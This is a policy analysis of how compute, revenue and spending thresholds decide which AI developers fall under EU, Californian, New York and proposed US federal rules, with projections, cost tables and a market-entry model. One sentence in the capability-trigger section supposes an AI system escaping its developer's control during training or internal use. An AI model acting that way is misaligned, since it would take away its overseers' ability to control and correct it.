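Suppose that at the end of 2026 a threshold of 10^26 FLOP happens to serve both aims. It covers as many developers as the regulator can handle, and 10^26 is also the least compute with which anyone could build some particular dangerous system. Training compute at the frontier then grows fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI has measured since 2020, and better methods divide the compute needed for the dangerous system by g each year. After t years, the regulator would need these two thresholds:

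To cover only developers near the frontier: 10^26 × 5^t

To keep covering the dangerous system: 10^26 ÷ g^t

The first is (5 × g)^t times the second. The table uses two of the published estimates of g, threefold and tenfold a year.

| End of | Covers only developers near the frontier | Covers the dangerous system (g = 3) | Covers the dangerous system (g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
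| 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 2029 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

After two years the thresholds differ by a factor of 225 if g is 3 and 2,500 if g is 10. At the chip prices projected earlier, the final training run for the dangerous system would cost $140 million at the end of 2026. Two years later it would cost about $7 million if g is 3 and $630,000 if g is 10. A regulator who had followed the first column would still have a short list of developers, but many unlisted developers could build the system.

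The fivefold growth may not continue, since the largest known training run dates from July 2025. Even if the largest runs stopped growing and the first column stayed at 10^26, the other two would keep falling, though the rate is very uncertain. A regulator who assumed threefold progress when it was actually tenfold would have a threshold 11 times too high by the end of 2028.

### The case for raising it

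In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues give three reasons to revise a threshold. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it. The two reasons to raise it are that a regulator can assess only so many models and that society may adapt to capabilities that were once dangerous, for instance by using other AI models for defence.

Adaptation is a good argument for raising the threshold for some risks. If software companies have used a model to find and fix their own security flaws, an attacker can do less damage with a similar model. The argument is weaker where a single attempt could do critical harm, unless defences are ready beforehand.

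The study recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Training compute doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to set a figure high enough to allow for the next doubling. When a capability spreads to smaller training runs, the study recommends that regulators try other tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would also cover old models that were trained inefficiently with a lot of compute and are now harmless. Regulators could avoid that by applying the lower threshold only to models trained after a certain date, though the study describes this as a serious complication.

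The study's case was based partly on a fear that the number of models would overwhelm regulators. Its projections for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. The known total that August was at least 36, near the bottom of the range. The recommended threshold also looks too high for its purpose, which was to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only three or four models were known to be above 10^26 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was not one of them.

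### Who can change the figure

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the US House, would let its thresholds move only upward. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could increase the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with the aim of covering the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. An Under Secretary who concluded that 10^25 operations were now enough to build a dangerous model would have to ask Congress for a new law. The states could not fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from adding similar duties.

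California reviews its definitions every year, but the legislature would have to amend the law to change them. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favours a higher compute threshold as the frontier advances. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this.

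The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold. Under Article 51(3), in the text at ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and can do so by delegated act, without a new law. The article lists two developments that might call for a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers will exceed it.

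The rest of the Act supports raising the threshold. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that qualified in 2024 might therefore not qualify in 2027, even with the same capabilities. The European Commission similarly says that updates are meant to ensure the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models.

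### The European dispute

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Few companies would have benefited at the time, since Mistral was the only EU developer thought to be above 10^25. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the classification.

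The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, while experts and governments continued to ask for one.

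The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since. It already had the power to change the compute threshold before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, giving it new delegated powers over matters such as machinery and high-risk systems. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists topics from the meeting ranging from industrial strategy to autonomous vehicles, but mentions no decision on the threshold.

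*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) judged that the Act's updating powers partly future-proof it. But when the Commission began enforcing the rules in August 2026, the threshold was still the 10^25 FLOP from 2023. Keeping the threshold there has extended the rules to more developers, because 10^25 FLOP fell from a fifth of the largest known training run at the end of 2023 to a fiftieth two years later.

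### The case for lowering it

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a falling threshold in a March 2023 essay in *Time*. He wanted an international ceiling on the compute that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling as training methods became more efficient.

A ceiling is a threshold above which training is illegal. It makes regulators much less likely to have too many models to assess, because no new models should exceed it. If governments could enforce it, a ceiling would also directly limit how many developers can build a dangerous system.

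The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty along these lines in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. It would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. In the example above, a successful research ban would bring g closer to 1, so the ceiling would not have to fall as quickly.

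Enforcement gets harder as the ceiling falls. With NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24 takes 290 chips, and a run of 10^22 takes three. Inspectors could probably find a site with 29,000 chips, but three would fit in an office. If methods improved tenfold a year, a ceiling that kept pace would fall from 10^26 to 10^22 in four years. At threefold a year, it would take a little over eight. A falling ceiling could therefore delay a dangerous system by some years, but it seems unlikely to work indefinitely without a limit on research.

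In a June policy framework written mainly for the US government, Anthropic (2026) also thinks the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. It proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, which a government agency would review each year. It does not call for a lower figure later, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

Lowering the compute threshold would do little within Anthropic's scheme, because the rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company that could build a dangerous model with a $7 million training run would be exempt however low the threshold was.

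### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

A frontier-connected threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would rise without anyone setting a new figure. Forecasts suggest it would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year, though this depends heavily on the forecasters' assumptions. Erben and colleagues consider this design but prefer to have a permanent expert body assess the threshold.

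The number of developers covered by a relative threshold doesn't look very steady over the past few years. With a threshold of one tenth of the compute used for the largest training run, it would have fallen from at least twelve at the end of 2024 to about five a year later. The others would have dropped out because xAI trained much larger models, even though their own models were as dangerous as before.

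Developers also could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover them. A company that began a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2025 would have been well above one tenth of the largest run, then below it once xAI announced Grok-3 in February. This uncertainty mostly favours developers, because the largest run so far can only grow, though estimates of its size can fall. When Epoch AI cut its estimate for Grok-3 by about a quarter, a threshold tied to that estimate would have dropped by as much, possibly covering companies that had planned to stay below it.

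Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could also influence the threshold through what they disclose. A leader could keep its rivals covered by the rule by keeping a huge training run secret, since announcing it would raise the threshold and exempt them. Confidential reports to the regulator would remove this choice. But if the regulator then published a threshold set at exactly one tenth of the leader's training compute, anyone could multiply by ten to learn the leader's total.

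A regulator could avoid some of these problems by raising the threshold on a published timetable that follows the general trend instead of a single run. The danger is that the trend might stop. Suppose the threshold had started at one tenth of Grok 4's compute in July 2025 and risen fivefold a year. It would have reached Grok 4's full compute about 17 months later, in December 2026, when no larger run was publicly known.

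None of these versions solves the problem that dangerous systems get cheaper to build. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to use the first models at a new level to learn what is coming, or to cover every model at that level. A threshold tied to the frontier suits the first purpose quite well. But the argument about critical attempts requires covering every model, because the twelfth developer to build a dangerous system could cause a disaster as easily as the first.

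### Triggers based on capability

A rule could apply to any model with a certain dangerous ability, however much compute it took. The rule would then cover more developers as more became able to build such models, an increase that a threshold tied to the frontier is designed to prevent. It would not keep the number of developers small, but it would give regulators a more accurate list of them.

The AI Act already lets the European Commission classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because of the kinds of data it takes in and produces. ESM3 would first have to count as a general-purpose model, which is less obvious for a protein model than for a chatbot. The Commission has also said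 that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

Someone still has to measure the capabilities. Developers have the best access to their models, but a developer whose duties begin at a certain test score has a reason not to test too thoroughly. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

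The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one for each model known to be above the threshold. An outside scientific panel can warn it about systemic risks and advise on how to classify models. But the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a briefing that is kept up to date. The Commission also seems to have found the compute threshold easier to work on than the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis reports that the internal note that made the threshold a priority for 2026 also moved work on the criteria down the list.

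Anthropic wants developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, but acknowledges that a mature group of evaluators does not exist yet. It worries that developers would shop around for the most lenient one, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

Timing is a harder problem for a capability trigger. A model's capabilities, unlike its training compute, are uncertain before training and hard for outsiders to check, so a capability trigger does worse than a compute threshold on both points California's department must consider. A test at release would also come too late if a system could escape its developer's control during training or internal use.

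A lower compute threshold, combined with an easier way for providers of harmless models to contest their classification, could let the rules cover efficient but dangerous models while sparing most others. The AI Act already lets providers contest a classification, but they have to prove their case, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

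Lowering the threshold is difficult because it would cover many more models. In the example with tenfold progress, the threshold would have to fall to 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2029. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above that level in 2025, or nine for each member of the Commission's evaluation unit.

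## Do spending and revenue tests cover fewer developers than compute tests?

When a law adds a spending or revenue test to a compute threshold, it can cover fewer developers than the threshold alone but never more. So far the American tests have probably made no difference at 10^26 FLOP, because the developers known to be above that threshold are all rich. At the European threshold of 10^25, such a test would probably exclude about four of the thirteen developers counted at the end of 2025. These tests should exclude more developers as training gets cheaper and developers with less money cross the thresholds.

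A spending test can also replace the compute threshold. It may then cover a developer that matches frontier capabilities with a small training run.

### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

As first written, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have covered any model trained with 10^26 operations and any model about as capable as one trained with that much compute in 2024. An amendment removed the capability criterion and added a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, considered this the change that severely weakened the bill. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the change was meant to keep the bill from covering ordinary models as computing got cheaper.

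Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, developers would have calculated the training cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold would have risen only with inflation. Officials could therefore have lowered the compute threshold as training methods improved, but they could not have covered a new model that cost $90 million to train. Fine-tuned versions of covered models had a lower threshold of $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

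California's next attempt, SB 53, tested the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. The bill used compute alone until July 2025, when a committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September the threshold was $500 million, which the committee's later analysis attributes to opposition concerns. The July draft had also let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer each year, but not to add poorer developers, however dangerous. The Attorney General would have had to ask the legislature to deal with them.

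The final test counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, including revenue that doesn't come from AI, according to the statutory text at Counsel Stack. Developers above the 10^26 compute threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that fewer developers qualify as large under the new test.

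The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House, uses a combined test of revenue and AI spending. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, meeting either test is enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want rules to apply to companies instead of models, offer a sample definition based only on spending on AI research and development.

| Rule or proposal | Financial test | Period | Compute also required |
|---|---|---|---|
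| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute worth over $100 million | One model | 10^26 |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, large developers | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year | 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Past 36 months | 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Past 36 months | 10^26 |
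| Anthropic's proposal | AI revenue over $500 million or AI R&D over $1 billion | One year | 10^25 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | AI R&D over $1 billion | Last calendar year, or planned for this one | None |

The FRONTIER Act's lower tier requires much less revenue than California's test. Spread over three years, its thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending come to about $17 million and $333 million a year. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would count as large under the federal bill but not under California's test.

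### How the tests change over time

A fixed sum usually buys more compute each year, so a test based on the cost of training rises in compute terms without anyone changing it. At the late-2026 prices used earlier, a final run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, $100 million will buy these amounts:

| End of | Compute that $100 million buys (FLOP) | Compute a model would need under SB 1047 (FLOP) |
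|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

The cost condition would have started to exclude models above the compute threshold only in late 2027. Until then, training a model with more than 10^26 operations would normally have cost more than $100 million. On NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 operations cost $100 million if each chip rents for $1.44 an hour, just below the lowest contract price in October 2025.

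Rents can also rise, which reduces the amount of compute that a fixed cost threshold corresponds to. At the October 2025 contract price of about $1.70 an hour, $100 million paid for 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later, at $2.74 an hour, it paid for 5.3 × 10^25. A test based on cost alone would therefore have covered smaller models in 2026 than in 2025, even though the models had not become more dangerous.

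A cost test falls behind the frontier even when it rises. Training compute for the largest models has been growing fivefold a year, more than three times as fast as the compute that a fixed sum buys. A developer whose training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, as frontier budgets have, goes from a $10 million run to a $100 million run in 22 months. So the number of developers above a cost threshold can keep growing, though more slowly than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

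Revenue tests cover more companies over time mainly because companies' sales grow, and much less because of inflation. California's definition does not adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation, so if prices rise 3 percent a year, the threshold will be worth about $444 million in today's money after four years. A company with $100 million in revenue now would take about 54 years to reach $500 million if its revenue grew only with inflation, but only four years if its revenue grew by half each year.

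Coverage also depends on the period a test measures. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as large in California only from 2027, and it can lose that status if its revenue falls. The FRONTIER Act would total a developer's AI spending over the past 36 months, on the first day of every month. If a developer spent $100 million on AI in its first year and increased that 3.5-fold each year, its total would pass $1 billion in the third year and $10 billion in the fifth. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds to allow for inflation and cheaper computing, but the increases would not be automatic. Anthropic's proposal adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation, but apparently not its R&D threshold.

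### Ten developers

The table below shows which of ten developers meet the financial part of each test in late 2026, and which compute thresholds they have probably passed. "Yes" and "no" mark cases that don't look close. The other entries are estimates, because few of these companies publish what they spend on AI.

| Developer | Compute passed (estimate) | $100m training run | $500m revenue | $50m revenue and $1bn AI spending | $5bn revenue and $10bn AI spending | $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI R&D | $1bn AI R&D |
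|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10^26 | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 10^26 | Likely | Yes, with affiliates | Yes | Likely, with affiliates | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 10^25, perhaps 10^26 | Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 10^25, perhaps 10^26 | Likely | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | 10^25 | Unclear | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
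| Aramco | 10^25 | Unlikely | Yes | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Mistral | 10^25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Moonshot | Probably 10^25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Just under 10^25 | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Unclear | No | Unlikely | No | Unclear | Unclear |

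Eight of the ten developers have probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and six have more than $500 million in revenue. But California's law applies only above 10^26 FLOP, and its revenue test excludes no developer known to have passed that threshold. OpenAI and xAI meet both tests, and Google and Anthropic do too if their largest training runs exceeded 10^26. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that California's two tests together caught only three models, from companies like OpenAI and xAI. At the end of 2025, three models had compute estimates above 10^26, so the revenue test did not reduce the count.

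Anthropic's proposal would make more difference, because many more developers have trained a model with over 10^25 FLOP. Of the thirteen counted at the end of 2025, the proposal would probably exclude Aramco, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, leaving nine. An American law might not apply to all nine, since three are Chinese.

Aramco is the clearest case of a large company with a small AI effort. Almost none of the Saudi oil company's revenue comes from AI, and its one model above 10^25 FLOP would have cost only about $14 million to train at late-2026 prices. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 and kept its revenue test, Aramco would count as a large developer and Mistral probably would not, even though AI is Mistral's whole business. A test based on AI revenue or AI spending would better reflect the small size of Aramco's AI effort.

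Moonshot was about three months behind the best closed model in December 2026, but it may be too small to meet any of the financial tests in the table. Its case is more worrying for anyone who wants a complete list of dangerous developers, because it could still make a critical attempt while off the regulator's list.

### What counts as spending, and whose

The reported cost of a training run can vary widely depending on what the developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could stay under a threshold by leaving out abandoned branches of training and computations they had to repeat. It recommends counting both, along with data preparation and the compute used to train a "teacher" model for distillation, but excluding openly available resources. A company that builds on another developer's published weights would then appear to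 have spent little, however capable its model.

Developers that design their own chips, such as Google, also pay much less for computing than others. SB 1047 avoided this problem by pricing everyone's compute at the average cloud rate. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act instead counts the amounts a company actually pays or incurs. It includes spending on AI security and evaluation as well as training, and it applies to any AI, so a company's work on product recommendations or self-driving cars would count toward the $1 billion threshold. It does not include spending on serving finished models to users. A company that uses one data centre for both training and serving customers would have to divide the bill, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to attribute more of it to serving customers.

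Free computing is a bigger gap. If a government gave a developer a year on a national supercomputer, the gift might not count as spending under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer paid nothing. SB 1047 would have counted it at market value. The difference could matter for state-backed laboratories, which may also have little revenue. Credits that a cloud company gives a start-up in exchange for shares are harder to classify, since the start-up has arguably paid for them.

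Counting affiliates' revenue is meant to stop a large company from avoiding the test by using a small subsidiary. California's definition covers any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under the same owner's control. xAI's revenue is therefore combined with that of the other companies Elon Musk controls. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose income might put it over a revenue threshold that it wouldn't reach alone. The revenue of an investor without control doesn't count, no matter how much it has invested.

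The FRONTIER Act may not count a parent company as an affiliate if it owns its AI laboratory directly. The federal bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way, which, read literally, leaves out direct control. California's law includes control "directly or indirectly". The omission is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well read the bill more broadly, but it would be easy to fix before the bill becomes law.

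A test that requires revenue can miss laboratories with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, set out to build a superintelligent AI before releasing any product. A laboratory like that could spend $20 billion and train the world's most capable model without becoming "large" under the FRONTIER Act, as long as it took in no more than $50 million over three years. Interest might push it over that limit, since the bill doesn't define gross revenue. At 4 percent, $1 billion in the bank earns $50 million in 15 months. But whether a company counts as large shouldn't depend on how it invests its spare cash. Anthropic's proposal handles this better, because spending $1 billion a year on R&D meets its test even without revenue.

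### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to an AI company as a whole based on a characteristic of the company, such as its R&D budget. They propose how to decide which companies to cover, but leave open whether the duties should be light, such as disclosure, or as strict as those on nuclear plants.

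Much of the argument for spending and revenue tests is that some of the dangers a company poses don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A rule that examines each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

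They compare AI companies to banks. A drug that was safe when it left the factory normally stays safe whatever its maker does next, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. An AI system seems closer to the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep probing it.

Covering the company also means regulators would not need to decide whether restarted runs count toward training compute, or how much a developer must change a model before it becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at coding, was almost certainly below SB 1047's compute threshold. A test based on OpenAI's yearly R&D spending would have covered it without anyone measuring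 its training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based test to need updating less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That may be true of the five to ten American companies they have in mind. But to keep the list short, regulators would still have to raise the $1 billion threshold as smaller developers' budgets grow.

Companies might try to avoid the test by splitting R&D among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat such entities as one company, for example in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. This answer seems good for the largest companies, but it's weaker for a developer just under the threshold whose costs nobody publishes, or for one in a country that won't share financial records.

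They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still pose special risks and need special rules, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else, which is a large concession to anyone worried about smaller developers. They argue that strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

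*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, had already made much of the opposing case before their paper appeared. It cautions against general tests of a company's size because a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, as DeepSeek did, while a size test might catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. The report mainly criticizes ordinary measures such as headcount, so its criticism applies only partly to a test of AI R&D spending. It does apply to California's own revenue test, although the report accepts revenue tests meant to protect start-ups.

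Heim and Koessler prefer training compute to spending as a test because compute is at least directly connected to what a model can do, whereas a company can spend $1 billion badly. The Center for Data Innovation would avoid both and have a federal agency define frontier models by dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also favors defining the frontier by performance, to include anything no more than a year behind the best. But it says laws keep using compute, revenue and spending because those measures are easier to administer and let companies tell in advance whether a rule will apply to them.

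A law can use different tests for different duties. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* presents a later draft statute by Ball that does this. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots are popular but whose R&D is small, would have to explain how its models behave. Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but has few users, would fall under the requirements for companies that do frontier research. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept a mixture of compute and spending tests as a reasonable intermediate step, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act contains. But because the bill requires a developer to meet all of its tests, it keeps the gaps in each. A rich laboratory can avoid coverage by training below 10^26, and one that trains above 10^26 can avoid the stricter duties by selling nothing.

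## Would the number of frontier developers stay small without any rule?

The number of developers at the frontier would probably stay small without any rule, because keeping up with the leaders now costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Cost does much less to limit the number within a year of the frontier. A licence or threshold is responsible only for any reduction below the number that cost alone would allow.

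### What the largest training runs cost

xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, cost about $490 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It took 246 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which works out at about $2 an hour. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the most expensive run to date from Epoch's data and finds that the record, adjusted for inflation, has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

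Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known earlier estimate of training costs in 2024. They studied 45 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, and counted the cost of energy and hardware wear during the final run. They found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $490 million, costs would have reached $1 billion around May 2026. At Epoch's newer estimate of 3.5-fold growth, they would have reached it around February. A billion-dollar run may well have happened, but no public estimate shows one.

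The final training run is also a small part of what a leading developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went into the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12 percent at Zhipu (Z.ai) and 23 percent at MiniMax.

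Total spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although much of that went to serving customers.

### The computers a newcomer would need

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. It expresses each developer's total as the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed.

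| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its computers use. Anthropic's depends largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google and Meta own more chips than their AI laboratories use, and Epoch had to guess what share the laboratories use, so Google DeepMind may actually have been ahead of OpenAI.

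Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists August 2025 long-term rental prices of about $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. At those prices, a newcomer would have paid $7.0–8.6 billion a year for a fleet the size of xAI's and $20–24 billion for one the size of OpenAI's. At the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying for H100s in October 2026, the xAI-sized fleet would cost almost $15 billion a year. The leaders are also spending more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

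A newcomer that wanted only to train one very large model would need much less compute than the leaders have. About 100,000 H100s, or 6 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, could repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days. But the newcomer would first need to know how to train the model well, and most of the leaders' research compute goes into finding that out.

The world has enough chips for more developers, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share left for others may shrink quickly. In the article's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the total and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, which would bring their share to about 80 percent within five years.

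A few companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 percent of AI computing power, and two of them run their own frontier laboratories. *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper on competition in generative AI, predicts that such control over specialised infrastructure will produce a concentrated market because incumbents can ration newcomers' access to it.

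Long contracts give the incumbents another advantage. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that compute bought at short notice costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. A start-up that can't commit to years of payments would have to pay the higher price.

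### How many firms a market can support

A standard model in economics shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. The price is

P = a − bQ

Here Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how much the price drops for each extra unit. Every unit costs c to supply. Each firm also pays a fixed cost F, such as the cost of developing a model, however much it sells.

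If a firm already sells q units, selling one more earns it P − c but lowers the price of the others by b each. The firm expands until the gain equals the loss, so P − c = bq. Since all n firms do the same, Q = nq, and substituting this into the price equation gives

q = (a − c) ÷ (b(n + 1))

Each firm's profit before fixed costs is (P − c)q, which equals bq², or

(a − c)² ÷ (b(n + 1)²)

New firms keep entering while this exceeds F. Setting it equal to F and solving for n gives the number at which entry stops:

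n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

If (a − c)²/b is 36 times F, the market supports five firms. With four times as many customers, b is one quarter as large, because an extra unit lowers the price less when more people are buying. Each firm then earns more towards its fixed cost, and the market supports 11 firms. If F quadruples instead, each firm must earn four times as much to cover it, and the market supports only two. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each entrant takes customers from the others and also lowers the price.

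For frontier AI, both the market and the fixed cost are growing fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, after more than quadrupling in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026). Suppose the market starts with five firms and quadruples in size every year. If fixed costs rise 3.5-fold a year, the market still has room for only five firms after two years. If they rise 2.4-fold a year, it has room for nine. Two companies' sales are a crude measure of the whole market, but the example shows that a fast-growing market need not bring in many new developers.

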